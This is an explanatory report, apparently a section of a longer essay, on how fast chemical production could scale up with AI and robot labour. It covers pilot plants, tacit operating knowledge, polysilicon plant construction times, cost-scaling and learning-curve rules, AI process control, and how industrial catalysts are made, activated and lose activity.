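A good recipe does little to establish how much of a chemical can be made. The median chemical in the US reporting data has a market of 178 tonnes a year, or nearly half a tonne a day. A laboratory that made 10 grams per experiment would have to run almost 50,000 experiments a day to match that.

Even going from grams to kilograms can require a separate project. In August 2026 the LIKAT institute in Rostock delivered the first ten kilograms of a new catalyst for turning carbon dioxide into fuel, and *Turning CO₂ into fuels* describes this as solving a key problem of scale. The ten kilograms were for a pilot plant, so tests of the catalyst in a complete process were still to come.

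The other difference is time, because a day-long test cannot show how fast a catalyst will lose activity over a year, or whether a deposit will block a pipe in the fifth month. Chemists can speed up some ageing by raising the temperature, but then they have to show that the material fails the same way it would in normal use. Running a hundred five-month tests side by side gives more results, but they still take five months.

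AI can shorten other parts of scale-up. *AI tool speeds up bioreactor development*, from November 2026, describes a tool that simulates the flow inside large bioreactors up to 10,000 times faster than before, so engineers can compare thousands of tank shapes and stirrers before they build one. Merrow finds simulation most useful when the materials are uniform and fully known, and less useful for solids and other mixtures.

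Good design does little to make up for missing measurements. In another of Merrow's cases, a team designing an aviation-biofuel plant skipped the pilot plant to save time. Deposits had formed in the bench reactor, so the team added a second reactor. It also added more catalyst in case some raw materials contained substances that would disable it, but nobody could list those substances, and the team had tested only laboratory-grade material. Late in the detailed design, the team found that it could not complete the heat and material balances and stopped the project indefinitely. A much more capable designer would have lacked the same measurements.

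However, a better designer might have seen sooner which facts were missing. Many of the failures Merrow describes happened because companies ignored well-known practice. They built pilot plants too late, tested with unrealistically clean materials, or let a deadline drive the work. AI systems that kept a full list of unknowns and did not proceed without the data would avoid some of these failures. The historical averages therefore overstate the delay caused by the chemistry itself, though nobody has measured by how much.

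In the RAND stages, research, project definition and design took 59 months on average. As a rough limit, if AI cut that by 90%, to 6 months, construction and start-up at their old pace would still bring the total to 37 months, or about three doublings at one a year. A process that needs a pilot plant may take up to 29 months longer at today's pace, because people must also design, build and start that plant. Faster building would therefore save time on both the pilot plant and the pioneer plant.

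### Whether unwritten skill would hold AI back

Operators and engineers have tacit knowledge of their plants that is not in any manual, such as which valve sticks in cold weather and what a bad batch looks like before the instruments show it. No one has this knowledge of a new plant yet, and an AI system cannot get it from textbooks.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, debate how much this matters. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and the textbooks. He thinks it quite possible that the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers each know the settings that keep a particular machine working. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on these tasks before then, because automating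 them is profitable, and that more capable systems will be able to do an unfamiliar job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Cotra's first reply is weaker for specialty chemicals than for chips. The interviewer, Clara Collier, pointed out that firms have less reason to train AI on the many suppliers further up the supply chain. A chip factory can earn back the cost of a lot of special training, but a plant that makes 178 tonnes of an additive probably cannot. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle such plants without it, as general language models took over many separate writing tasks. For small chemical plants, Cotra's argument therefore depends almost entirely on the second reply, that a capable system can learn an unfamiliar plant quickly.

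Evidence from the process industries gives Lee some support. When a finished technology goes unused, the expertise behind it starts to disappear, and Merrow finds that good documents never fully replace the developers. He advises keeping the research team available until start-up ends. In oil refining, which seldom introduces new processes, each new step adds 11% to the cost overrun, compared with about 3% across all industries. He attributes part of this to lost expertise. RAND's report *Industry Information Practices and the Failure to Remember* examines how companies keep such information.

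But the same data suggest that firms can overcome inexperience. When a technology is new to a company but not to its industry, cost overruns rise by only about 8 percentage points on average. These companies usually had skilled staff and often bought data from a licensor, so they were much better off than the survivors in Lee's story. AI systems in a robot economy would probably be better off too, because they would start with working plants and people to learn from.

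Operating data could replace some of the missing experience. Instruments in a continuous plant record temperatures, pressures and flows around the clock, and cameras could record what operators see. But good operators hold a plant steady, so years of records may cover only a narrow range of conditions. The most useful records come from start-ups, breakdowns and bad batches. An owner of twenty similar plants has far more of these records than an owner of one, which gives large producers another advantage.

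Trial and error costs much more in a full-sized plant than in a small vessel. Software firms can release a product and repair it later, but *The Lost Art of Technology Innovation in the Process Industry*, from IPA, reports that this approach has failed every time in IPA's records of process plants. At best the repairs were extremely slow and costly, and at worst the owners abandoned the plant or had an industrial accident. AI systems would therefore have to learn mostly in pilot plants and simulations, or by making small changes to a plant that already runs.

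Access to working plants probably matters more than intelligence. A producer that lets AI systems watch its plants for a year or two, while experienced people still run them, could transfer most of the skill to new plants and lose perhaps a few months in start-up. A newcomer without that access would have to go back to the pilot stage, where each attempt takes about two and a half years at the present pace.

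## How long it takes to build or copy a plant

A producer that already runs a good plant can skip the pilot stage and build a second plant from the same drawings. How long this takes depends heavily on who builds it and where. Polysilicon, the very pure silicon used in solar cells and chips, makes a good comparison because companies have built similar plants in several countries. In the usual process, silicon metal reacts with hydrogen chloride to form a liquid called trichlorosilane, distillation columns purify it, and reactors deposit pure silicon from it onto rods.

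### Polysilicon plants in three countries

On December 18, 2021 (EnergyTrend), the Chinese producer Daqo agreed with the city of Baotou, in Inner Mongolia, to build a plant for 100,000 tonnes a year of solar-grade polysilicon and 1,000 tonnes of chip-grade. The project had its energy permit three weeks later (Daqo New Energy, 2022). Daqo New Energy had scheduled construction to start in early 2022, but crews broke ground in December 2021 (Yicai Global, *China's Daqo Boosts Output of Key Solar Panel Material Amid Hot Demand*). By early January 2023 they had finished more than 80% of the work (PVTIME, *17.3 Billion Yuan! Xinjiang Daqo to Launch High Purity Silicon Material Project*). They finished the rest in April, and the plant reached full capacity in June (TaiyangNews, *Daqo’s Production Capacity Expands*).

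The German company Wacker took far longer to build a smaller plant in Charleston, Tennessee. In April 2011 it planned to spend $1.5 billion on 15,000 tonnes of capacity and to open in late 2013, according to PV Tech's *Wacker Chemie starts construction of polysilicon plant in US* (2011). It started up the first sections in December 2015 and expected to reach full capacity in the third quarter of 2016, according to Wacker's *US $2.5 billion plant investment*.

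| | Daqo, Baotou | Wacker, Charleston |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity (tonnes a year) | 101,000 | over 20,000 |
| Cost | about $1.3 billion | about $2.5 billion |
| Ground-breaking to first start-up | 15 months | about 57 months |
| First start-up to full capacity | 3 months | 7 to 9 months (planned) |
| Total | 18 months | about 65 months |

Wacker postponed the start of its plant, which added 18 months to the project, according to Wacker's *Tennessee*. The price of polysilicon had collapsed during construction, so the company had little reason to hurry. Without that delay, the project would have taken about 47 months, still more than two and a half times as long as Daqo's.

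Wacker used the same process as in its two German plants, but it had never built a polysilicon plant on an empty site. It put up 34 buildings and installed about 100,000 instruments and valves, with 3,500 workers on site at the peak. The distillation columns, some of them over 60 metres tall, came by ship from Europe and then by river barge. The site manager said that many German practices had to be adapted, partly because American building rules and approval procedures were different. The first group of operators trained for six months in a school set up for the purpose and another six at a plant in Germany.

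A plant in Oman helps to separate the effect of location from the effect of the builder. It has the same 100,000-tonne capacity as the main part of Daqo's Baotou plant, and the Oman plant's chairman, Zhang Longgen, was Daqo's chief executive when the Baotou project began. Chinese firms designed and built the Oman plant to Chinese standards and shipped more than 100 large pieces of equipment from China, according to Bloominglobal. The project began in March 2024, took nearly two years to start producing and cost about $1.7 billion, according to OPIS's *USP's Polysilicon Project Goes Live in Oman, Eyes US and India Markets*. It took about eight months longer than Baotou to start producing and cost a quarter more. Distance and an unfamiliar country therefore probably explain only a small part of Wacker's extra time.

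Chinese companies have planned even faster projects. GCL-Poly broke ground in September 2020 and aimed to have 30,000 tonnes of capacity by June 2021, according to PV Tech's *GCL-Poly breaks ground on new polysilicon facility* (2020). But plans are weaker evidence than finished plants. East Hope, another Chinese producer, started building in April 2016 and promised at least 100,000 tonnes by 2019, but had 40,000 at the end of 2020, according to Bernreuter Research's *Is Xinjiang becoming a hot potato for polysilicon producers?*.

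Assembly factories take less time to build. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that a new robot factory usually takes 10 to 12 months in China, or 6 to 9 at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. Daqo's 18 months is about one and a half times the usual Chinese figure.

### The stages and how they overlap

The next table gives rough times for building a hypothetical copy of a medium-sized plant in the United States or Europe. These times are typical for the industry.

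| Stage | Months after the decision | What mainly sets the length |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting the drawings to the site | 0–6 | Skilled labour |
| Permits | 0–10 | Paperwork |
| Making vessels, columns and compressors | 3–18 | Labour, and queues at the makers |
| Earthworks and foundations | 10–16 | Labour, and some waiting for concrete |
| Steel frames and placing equipment | 15–20 | Labour and cranes |
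| Piping, wiring and instruments | 17–26 | Labour |
| Testing, cleaning and drying | 24–28 | Labour and physical waits |
| Filling, starting and raising output | 28–34 | Physical waits and fault-finding |

End to end, these stages would take 61 months. Overlapping them cuts the total to 34.

Engineers copying a plant can reuse the reactor and column designs, but they have to redesign the foundations, drainage and outside connections because soil, climate, water and power differ from site to site. They order the large equipment long before this work is done. A big compressor can take more than a year, because its maker casts and machines the parts for each order and then runs the machine on a test stand. Ordering early is risky for a first plant, because a late change in the process may make a vessel the wrong size, but it is much less risky for a copy of a working plant.

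Piping often takes more hours of work than any other job on the site. Welders join thousands of sections of pipe, inspectors check the welds, and electricians then connect the instruments. Piping can begin in one part of the plant while cranes are still placing equipment in another. Start-up also overlaps with construction. Daqo held its commissioning ceremony in March 2023, the month before its crews finished building. In Charleston, the steam, cooling water, nitrogen and other services were started first because every other section needs them.

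Some steps have to come in order. Builders must lay a foundation before they stand a column on it, and weld a pipe before they pressure-test it.

### Waits that extra labour cannot shorten

A few delays come from physics and chemistry, though engineers can often reduce them by planning ahead.

| Wait | Usual length | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete gaining strength | A week to reach about two-thirds of its 28-day strength | Heat it, use faster cement, or cast blocks in advance |
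| Soft clay settling under a load | Months | Drive piles down to firmer ground |
| Heat-treating thick welds | About an hour for each 25 mm of steel, plus slow heating and cooling | Do it in the workshop |
| Drying a furnace's brick or concrete lining | Several days | Very little; trapped steam can burst the lining |
| Leak-testing gas systems | About a day per section | Test many sections at once |
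| Drying pipes and vessels | Days to weeks | Use more dry gas, heat or a vacuum |

The leak test takes a day because a small leak lowers the pressure very slowly. Suppose a crew fills 100 cubic metres of pipes and vessels with nitrogen at ten times atmospheric pressure. A leak of one litre a minute, measured at atmospheric pressure, releases only 0.14% of the nitrogen in a day. Cooling the gas by 0.4 °C lowers its pressure by the same percentage, so the crew compares readings taken at the same hour on successive days. Robots could not make the pressure fall faster, but they could check every joint with a gas detector and might find the leak within hours.

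Drying matters especially in a polysilicon plant. Crews usually pressure-test pipes with water because compressed gas stores far more energy, which makes a burst much more dangerous. But any water left behind reacts with trichlorosilane to form hydrochloric acid, which corrodes the pipe, and solid silica, which can block it.

The longest wait normally comes after start-up. Operators heat equipment slowly so that it does not crack, and run each column until the liquid on every level settles at the right composition. They discard or reprocess whatever fails its purity test. An earlier Daqo plant, with a capacity of 35,000 tonnes a year, began pilot production in December 2021, and Daqo New Energy (2021) expected it to reach full capacity by the end of March, less than four months later. The company was already making 70,000 tonnes a year by the same method. Recycle loops can take about as long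 to settle. In the earlier example, an impurity took two months to reach its final level, although the operators of a copied plant would know that level in advance.

### The six-tenths rule

The rule that a plant's cost rises with its capacity to the power 0.6 is one case of a more general formula:

*C*₂ / *C*₁ = (*Q*₂ / *Q*₁)^*E*

Here *C* is the cost of each plant, *Q* is its capacity and *E* is the scale exponent. Process Engineering's *COST/CAPACITY RELATIONSHIPS from first principles* (2000) gives the usual range of *E* as 0.6 to 0.75. Ten plants of one-tenth the size together cost 2.5 times as much as one large plant if *E* is 0.6, as in the earlier examples, and 1.8 times as much if it is 0.75.

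AIChE's *Scaling Laws In Process Engineering* advises engineers to estimate a whole plant's exponent by splitting the cost into its main components, judging how each one scales and combining the results. Suppose that vessels make up half the cost and have an exponent of 0.6, compressors and pumps make up 30% with an exponent of 0.8, and instruments make up 20% with an exponent of 0.2, because a large vessel needs hardly any more thermometers than a small one. Weighting each exponent by its share of the cost gives 0.58 for the plant.

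Jones, who worked for Dow Chemical, argues in *Why Big Always Wins* that bigger equipment always makes better use of capital when the job is to hold or move material. Jones uses folded paper boxes to demonstrate the saving in wall area described earlier. But the wall of a steel pressure vessel has to get thicker as the vessel gets wider, so the weight of steel rises in direct proportion to the volume. A large pressure vessel therefore saves almost nothing on steel, though it still saves on welding, valves and instruments.

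Size also explains only part of the cost difference between real plants. By the six-tenths rule, a plant like Wacker's but with five times the capacity would cost about $6.6 billion, or $66,000 per tonne of annual capacity. Daqo paid about $13,000 per tonne. The remaining factor of five presumably reflects cheaper labour and equipment, ten more years of industry experience, and a plant intended mainly for solar cells rather than chips.

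*Market Growth, Economies of Scale, and Plant Size* (Lieberman, 1987) compared explanations for the size of new plants making 22 chemicals. It found that firms mostly built close to the largest size that the technology of the day allowed. New plants got steadily larger over the years, but the trend was unrelated to market growth or the strength of economies of scale. Companies therefore do not seem to choose plant sizes by carefully applying the formula. Owners in a hurry might choose differently, so today's typical plant size is a poor guide to the smallest size worth building.

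### How much costs fall with repetition

Building the same thing again usually makes it cheaper. If each doubling of the number built cuts the cost of a unit by 20%, the second costs 80% as much as the first, the fourth 64% and the tenth 48%. The average over the first ten is 63%. Ten plants of one-tenth the size would then cost 1.6 times as much as one large plant, instead of the 2.5 times they would cost without savings from repetition. From about the eighteenth copy on, each small plant would cost no more per tonne than the large one.

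The result depends heavily on the learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time the number of plants built doubles. At 10%, ten small plants would cost twice as much as the large one, and a firm would have to build about 430 small plants before the newest matched the large plant's cost per unit of capacity.

Published rates differ mainly because they measure different costs. Hess (1985), in *Review of Cost Improvement Literature with Emphasis on Synthetic Fuel Facilities*, found rates of 5% to 40%, typically 20% to 30%, for the full cost or price of a product. IHS Markit's *Experience Curves* (2001) puts the rate for petrochemicals at 25%. But the cost of building a plant on site falls by no more than about 10% per doubling, according to Weber and Snowden-Swan in *The economics of numbering up a chemical process enterprise*. The higher figures also include savings from what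 operators learn after the plant opens.

Weber and Snowden-Swan quote a formula that Merrow fitted to more than 40 chemical processes, in which the learning rate averages about 20%. In simplified form:

learning rate (%) = 7.7 + 3.2*N* − 6.5*S* − 5*B* − 5*L*

*N* is the number of process steps. *S* is 1 if the main process handles solids, *B* is 1 for a basic chemical such as sulfuric acid, and *L* is 1 if the product is a liquid; otherwise each is 0. A four-step plant making a liquid specialty chemical should therefore have a learning rate of about 15%. The formula did fairly well on equipment that removes sulfur from power-station smoke. It predicts a rate of 14%, and the actual installation cost fell by 12% with each doubling of total capacity, over a thirtyfold increase. However, this is only one check, and the process is much simpler than those in most chemical plants.

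Lieberman (1984), in *The Learning Curve and Pricing in the Chemical Processing Industries*, used data on 37 chemical products to separate learning from other causes of falling prices. The effect of learning was strong, consistent and larger than the effect of scale. It tracked an industry's cumulative output and investment rather than the number of years that had passed. If that holds, an economy that doubles every year will also learn faster each year. Lieberman studied prices, though, and competition may have caused some of the fall by reducing profits.

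Copying a plant does not by itself make the next one cheaper. *What's Experience Got to Do With It?* examines 221 specialty chemicals from one large American company, using detailed records and interviews. Costs fell most in line with output for products on which the company had run specific projects, especially process research. Production experience had generally not prompted or guided that research. Today a company can rarely justify paying chemists to improve a process that makes a few truckloads a year. AI research labour would make such work affordable for many more small products.

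Hess also reports that innovative process plants take four or five years to overcome their basic performance problems. Copies of a plant share its faults, so an owner who wants a hundred copies should run the first plant for some months before finalizing the design of the rest.

### Modular plants and small flow reactors

Engineers use "modular" to mean two different things. The first is building sections of a large plant in a workshop, each in a steel frame, and joining them on site. Crews can then work indoors with good tools while others dig the foundations. This does not make the plant smaller, and roads, bridges and cranes limit the size of each section.

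The other is to run many small identical units instead of one large one. Chemical engineers call this numbering up, and AIChE's *Will It Cost Less to Scale Up or Number Up Your Process?* (2021) discusses when it saves money. It has worked best where output depends on surface area. Chlorine producers use rows of identical electrolysis cells, and desalination plants use thousands of identical membrane cartridges. Doubling the output of either takes twice the surface area whatever the size of the units, so small units lose little. Owners of polysilicon plants similarly add deposition capacity by installing more reactors of a standard size.

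Small plants also make sense when the raw material is scattered, like farm waste, or the product is hard to transport, like chlorine, hydrogen peroxide and other reactive chemicals, according to Weber and Snowden-Swan. They calculate that the first small plant to turn sewage sludge and manure into oil would cost $166,300 per barrel a day of capacity. The 1,500th would cost $15,800 at a 20% learning rate and $54,740 at 10%. They call their costs highly uncertain. Because the early plants are more expensive, the average cost of all 1,500 at the 20% rate would be nearly 50% higher than the cost of the last.

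Continuous-flow reactors apply the same idea to reactions that release a lot of heat, which take place as the liquid flows through a narrow tube. In the earlier example, a vessel a metre wide needed coolant 42 °C colder than its contents. A tube 5 mm wide has 200 times as much wall area per litre, so with the same reaction and the same kind of wall, it needs coolant only 0.2 °C colder. Makers of drugs and explosives use such reactors for nitrations, which can run out of control in a large tank.

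Two or three cabinets of coiled tube could supply the US market for the median reported chemical, provided the reaction is fast. Half a kilometre of 5 mm tube holds 10 litres. If the liquid needs ten minutes to react, 60 litres an hour come out. At 400 grams of product per litre and 8,000 hours a year, that is 192 tonnes, slightly more than the median market.

Many reactions need hours, however, and others make solids. Crystals that would sink harmlessly in a tank can block a narrow tube. If many tubes run in parallel, the liquid flows through the others, so operators may not notice the blockage until the product is off specification. Small size helps reactors that need cooling, but it makes furnaces and other hot equipment waste more heat. A furnace of the same shape and one-tenth the volume loses 2.2 times as much heat through its walls for each tonne it processes.

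Distillation columns scale down even less well. A column's height depends on the purity required, and its capacity depends on its cross-section. A column with one-tenth of the capacity is just as tall but 32% as wide, so it needs 32% as much wall. Ten small columns therefore need 3.2 times as much wall as one large column, plus ten sets of pumps and instruments. Since most specialty chemicals need purification, a sensible compromise is often to have many small reactors feed one large column.

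Labour used to be the other argument against small units, because each one needed somebody to watch it. *An Optimal Multiple Stopping Approach to Infrastructure Investment Decisions* (2015) argues that automation has largely removed this cost. It calculates how cheap small units would have to be to compete with large ones, if small units arrive within three years and last up to five years, while large ones take five years to arrive and last 25. The short life would be easier to accept in an economy whose needs were expected to change every year.

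### AI control of working plants

Ordinary chemical plants have long been automated. A standard controller compares one measurement, such as a temperature, with its target and adjusts one valve. This works poorly where each valve affects many measurements, as in some distillation columns. At one such column, in an ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, operators set the critical valves by hand because neither standard controllers nor more advanced ones could do the whole job (Chemical Processing, *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

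The control company Yokogawa replaced the operators' adjustments with software trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from how the results score. Yokogawa and a Japanese university had developed the algorithm in 2018. According to Yokogawa (2022), it can learn from a limited number of trials even with many sensors and valves to account for. European Rubber Journal's *ENEOS Materials* reports that the first test ran for 35 consecutive days, from January 17 to February 21, 2022.

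The software then ran the column for almost a year, and in March 2023 the owner adopted it permanently. Yokogawa (2023) calls this the first formal adoption of reinforcement learning to control a plant directly. The longer run is much better evidence than the 35 days, because a column behaves differently in summer and winter. According to Yokogawa, steam use and carbon dioxide emissions were 40% lower than under manual control, and the column stopped making off-specification product. A later case study, Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, reports that the software still runs the column. In 2025 the oil company Aramco began using several of Yokogawa's AI controllers at its Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia.

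These results come from the company that sells the software, and the 40% saving is relative to manual valve control. A column that already had good automatic control would gain less. The Yokkaichi column was also already in steady use, so its results don't show that AI can start up a new plant faster.

AI control could still save time on a copied plant, because its owner would not have to train as many people. Wacker's first operators needed a year of training. Engineers can copy a control program to a second plant in minutes, though they would have to test it there and retrain it if the equipment differs. Keeping the plants identical would avoid that retraining.

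### What robot crews could shorten

A construction crew in a Western country works about 50 hours a week. A robot that works at human speed and spends a tenth of its time on charging and repairs works about 150. Adding a second human crew to the same shift less than doubles the work done, because welders in a narrow pipe rack get in each other's way. Robots avoid this crowding because they add hours by working through the night.

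The imagined 34-month project gives a rough idea of the effect. On its critical path, the chain of jobs that sets the finishing date, the owner orders the large equipment after 3 months. Making the equipment takes 15 months, finishing installation and piping takes another 8, completing the tests takes 2, and starting up and reaching full output takes 6.

| Part of the critical path | Human crews (months) | Robot crews (months) |
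|---|---|---|
| Before ordering equipment | 3 | 0 |
| Making the equipment | 15 | 5 |
| Installation and piping | 8 | 3 |
| Remaining tests and drying | 2 | 1 |
| Start-up to full output | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 34 | 12 |

The robot figures assume that workshops also run day and night, that the new plant is a close copy of an earlier one, and that AI systems with experience of the earlier plant start up the new one. The 3 months for start-up match Daqo's time with human workers. The total is two-thirds of the 18 months Daqo needed. This seems plausible because Chinese crews already work faster than the Western crews in the example.

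Buying the large equipment in advance would save more time. If the vessels and compressors were already in a warehouse, the first long job would be the foundations, which would take about 2 months, instead of making the equipment, which takes 5. The total would fall to 9 months. An owner can do this only for a standard design, and has to tie up money in equipment that may sit unused.

Robots can't make regulators issue permits faster. If permits took ten months and no one could dig before they were granted, the project would take 19 months even with the equipment waiting on site. AI could write the application in a day and answer the regulator's questions immediately, but public hearings and seasonal wildlife surveys have fixed lengths unless a government changes the law. Daqo got an energy permit in three weeks, which shows that a willing government can complete at least part of the permitting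 quickly.

Even if labour took no time, concrete would still have to harden, linings and pipes to dry, and columns to settle. Together these waits would take between two and five months, mostly after start-up. Ten copies of a plant could go through them at the same time, so building ten would take about as long as building one, provided that workshops could deliver ten sets of equipment at once.

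## Catalysts

After builders finish a chemical plant's pipes and wiring, its owner often still has to fill the reactors with catalyst, sometimes hundreds of tonnes, and activate it in place. This takes days or weeks for most catalysts, and their raw materials are plentiful. Catalysts that contain precious metals are harder to make in larger quantities, because the world mines only about 7 tonnes of iridium and 22 tonnes of rhodium a year.

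### How a solid catalyst works

Nitrogen and hydrogen can combine into ammonia, but they hardly react when they simply mix, even at 450 °C. One of the strongest bonds in chemistry holds the two atoms of a nitrogen molecule together. An iron catalyst breaks the reaction into easier steps:

1. Nitrogen molecules stick to the iron surface, which chemists call adsorption, and split into single atoms.
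2. Hydrogen molecules also stick and split.
3. Each nitrogen atom picks up three hydrogen atoms, one at a time.
4. The new ammonia molecule leaves the surface, and its place becomes free.

Splitting the nitrogen is the slowest step, but it takes far less energy on iron than in the open gas. The rate of a reaction is roughly proportional to exp(−*E*/*RT*), where *E* is the energy barrier, *R* is the gas constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At 450 °C, lowering the barrier by 100 kilojoules per mole makes the reaction about 17 million times faster. A reactor of 150 cubic metres can make 3,500 tonnes of ammonia a day with a catalyst. According to Sneed (2024) in *Ammonia synthesis*, a training course from the catalyst maker Johnson Matthey, the reactor would have to be as big as the solar system to make that much without one.

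A catalyst speeds up the reverse reaction too, so it does not change how much ammonia the gas can eventually contain. That maximum falls as the gas gets hotter, so a better catalyst helps by making the reaction fast enough at a lower temperature. The catalyst's surface must hold nitrogen strongly enough to split it, but hold ammonia weakly enough that it leaves and does not block the surface.

Because the reaction happens only on the surface, the shape of the iron matters as much as its composition. Ammonia plants receive their catalyst as lumps of iron oxide with almost no pores and a surface area of 0.02 square metres per gram. When hydrogen removes the oxygen, the crystals keep their size but fill with pores, and the surface area grows to about 18 square metres per gram. The iron in one large reactor has a surface area of over 5,000 square kilometres. Makers add a little alumina and lime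 to keep the pores from collapsing, and potassium to make the iron more active.

Two lumps of catalyst with the same chemical composition can perform very differently, so a competitor cannot copy a catalyst just by analysing it. Even the maker cannot easily see the working surface, because it forms only inside the reactor. The Swiss company Clariant studies this surface at high pressure and temperature with two Max Planck institutes, according to BCInsight's *Highly optimised ammonia synthesis catalysts* (2022).

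### Making a batch

The catalyst for making methanol, a raw material for many wood adhesives, consists of copper, zinc oxide and alumina. Its production is a good example of how factories make catalysts. The times below are typical for the industry.

| Step | Usual time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Precipitation | 1–3 hours | Operators mix dissolved metal salts with sodium carbonate, and a fine solid forms |
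| Ageing | 1–6 hours | The crystals rearrange in the warm liquid |
| Filtering and washing | Several hours to a day | Water carries away the sodium, which would harm the catalyst |
| Drying | 10–24 hours | Warm air removes the water |
| Calcining | 5–12 hours | Heating to about 300 °C turns the carbonates into oxides |
| Shaping | Several hours to a day | Presses form the powder into pellets |
| Loading | 1 to several days | Workers fill the reactor evenly |
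| Activation | 2–4 days | Hydrogen turns the copper oxide into copper |

The factory steps take two to four days in all. More workers would not shorten most of them. If water boils inside a pellet, the steam can crack the pellet. If the solid gets too hot during calcining or activation, its tiny crystals merge and lose surface area. Activation is especially delicate because the reaction of copper oxide with hydrogen gives off a lot of heat, so operators start with about 1% hydrogen in nitrogen and raise the concentration slowly. But a factory with more tanks, dryers and kilns can run more batches at once.

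Makers of precious-metal catalysts usually use impregnation instead of precipitation. They soak ready-made porous pellets in a solution of the metal, then dry and calcine them. A pellet may need only a few tenths of a percent of platinum. The drying rate determines where the platinum ends up, since evaporating water can carry it to the outside of the pellet. Ammonia catalyst is cruder to make. The factory melts iron oxide with the additives at about 1,600 °C, then cools, crushes and sieves it.

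### The catalyst in one ammonia plant

The reactor in Sneed's example holds 150 cubic metres of iron oxide catalyst, or 420 tonnes at a typical packed density of 2.8 tonnes per cubic metre. Workers have to pack it evenly, because the gas would otherwise rush through the loose patches. Equipment from Casale, a Swiss designer of ammonia reactors, loads about one cubic metre an hour, according to Nitrogen+Syngas' *Safe handling and start-up of ammonia synthesis catalyst* (2021). At that rate, filling the reactor would take just over six days around the clock. A distributing head from Johnson Matthey and the engineering company thyssenkrupp loads catalyst in a tenth of the time of the traditional method, in which workers vibrate the bed after adding each 30 cm of catalyst.

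Activation takes longer to speed up. Hydrogen removes oxygen from the iron oxide and forms water, which poisons the iron that has already formed. Catalyst makers therefore usually limit water in the gas to between 1,000 and 3,000 parts per million. Activating 420 tonnes produces about 125 tonnes of water. At 2,000 parts per million, the plant has to circulate 78 million cubic metres of gas (measured at atmospheric pressure) to carry this water away. If the compressor moves 700,000 cubic metres an hour, that takes 4.6 days.

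Real activations take about this long when they go well. Sneed says a good crew needs four or five days, but ten days is common and some crews have taken more than 20. The plant's start-up heater or compressor often causes the delay, rather than the catalyst. Slow measurement also adds time. A water reading can take three or four hours with the older laboratory methods, so operators stay well below the limit. Clariant sells an infrared instrument that measures the water continuously, and operators at one European plant used it in 2019 to stay close to the limit throughout.

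Plant owners can buy catalyst that the maker has already activated and then covered with a thin skin of oxide. It costs twice as much but takes only one or two days to prepare. It can also catch fire, because if the skin breaks, the iron reacts with air and heats up, which damages more of the skin. At one plant, after workers had sieved the catalyst unnecessarily, it reached 160 °C during loading and they had to cool it with nitrogen. Most owners use the more expensive catalyst only in the first layer. An economy short of time could use it in every layer, and one of the waits that set the minimum start-up time would then take about a day.

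Once active, the catalyst lasts for years. Running 350 days a year, the plant makes 1.2 million tonnes of ammonia annually, so the catalyst used per tonne of ammonia is tiny:

| Catalyst life (years) | Ammonia made (million tonnes) | Catalyst per tonne of ammonia (grams) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.1 | 69 |
| 10 | 12.3 | 34 |
| 20 | 24.5 | 17 |

*Heterogeneous Catalyst Deactivation and Regeneration* (Argyle and Bartholomew, 2015) puts the life of ammonia catalyst at 5 to 10 years. Johnson Matthey's *Ammonia synthesis* (2021) reports that most loads of one of its catalysts last well over 10 years and some over 20. The company has an interest in reporting a long life, but its figure is specific to one modern product. Newer plant designs also need less catalyst. Rasmussen and Malan (2025), who work for Topsoe, write in *NARTC 2025 Conference Newspaper* that a Topsoe plant that removes unreactive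 gases first could make 6,000 tonnes of ammonia a day with less than 150 cubic metres of catalyst. If the catalyst lasted ten years, that would be at most 20 grams per tonne of ammonia.

Old ammonia catalyst rarely stops a plant. In one ten-year record that Sneed presents, operators raised the pressure by 9% to compensate for the ageing catalyst, and output fell by only 0.6%. Owners often replace the catalyst because the vessel needs inspection or a part inside it has broken. In 2026 a Turkish plant replaced its catalyst and the 36-year-old internal structure that held it, and production rose 13%, according to ChemXplore's *thyssenkrupp Uhde completes İGSAŞ ammonia converter cartridge and catalyst replacement*. Some of that gain probably came from the new structure.

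### Refinery cracking

Oil refineries use much more catalyst. In catalytic cracking, a fine powder of zeolite, a porous mineral of aluminium, silicon and oxygen, breaks heavy oil into petrol and raw materials for plastics. The hot powder and the oil rise together through a pipe for 3 to 8 seconds, according to *Waste Refinery*. In that time, carbon known as coke coats the powder. The powder then flows to a second vessel, where air burns off the coke, and returns to the oil at 650 to 700 °C.

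Every trip also permanently damages some of the catalyst, so refiners keep removing a little old powder and adding fresh. *A way to reuse petrochemical wastes through the partial substitution of cement* (Niewiadomski, Cisiński and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the world's cracking units use 0.16 kg of catalyst per barrel and process 15 million barrels a day. At 300 working days a year, that is over 700,000 tonnes of catalyst. This total is calculated rather than counted, and earlier estimates ranged from 200,000 to 840,000 tonnes a year.

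A barrel of heavy oil weighs about 0.145 tonnes, so cracking uses roughly 1.1 kg of catalyst per tonne of oil. That is over 30 times what the ammonia plant uses per tonne of ammonia, if the ammonia catalyst lasts ten years. The cracking unit circulates 4 to 9 tonnes of catalyst for each tonne of oil, so an average grain passes through the reactor several thousand times before it leaves the unit.

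### How catalysts lose activity

Argyle and Bartholomew sort the causes of catalyst deactivation into six groups. The most important causes are poisoning (an impurity sticks to the surface and stays there), coking, and sintering (heat makes small crystals merge into larger ones).

Very small amounts of sulfur can poison a nickel catalyst. At 450 °C, hydrogen sulfide at 1 to 10 parts per billion covers half of a nickel surface, and 0.1 to 1 part per million covers more than 90%. A fully covered surface holds 44 billionths of a gram of sulfur per square centimetre, so just over 2 kg of sulfur would cover all the nickel surface in a tonne of catalyst that has 5 square metres of it per gram. Most poisons stay on the surface permanently, so plants remove sulfur from the gas before it reaches the catalyst.

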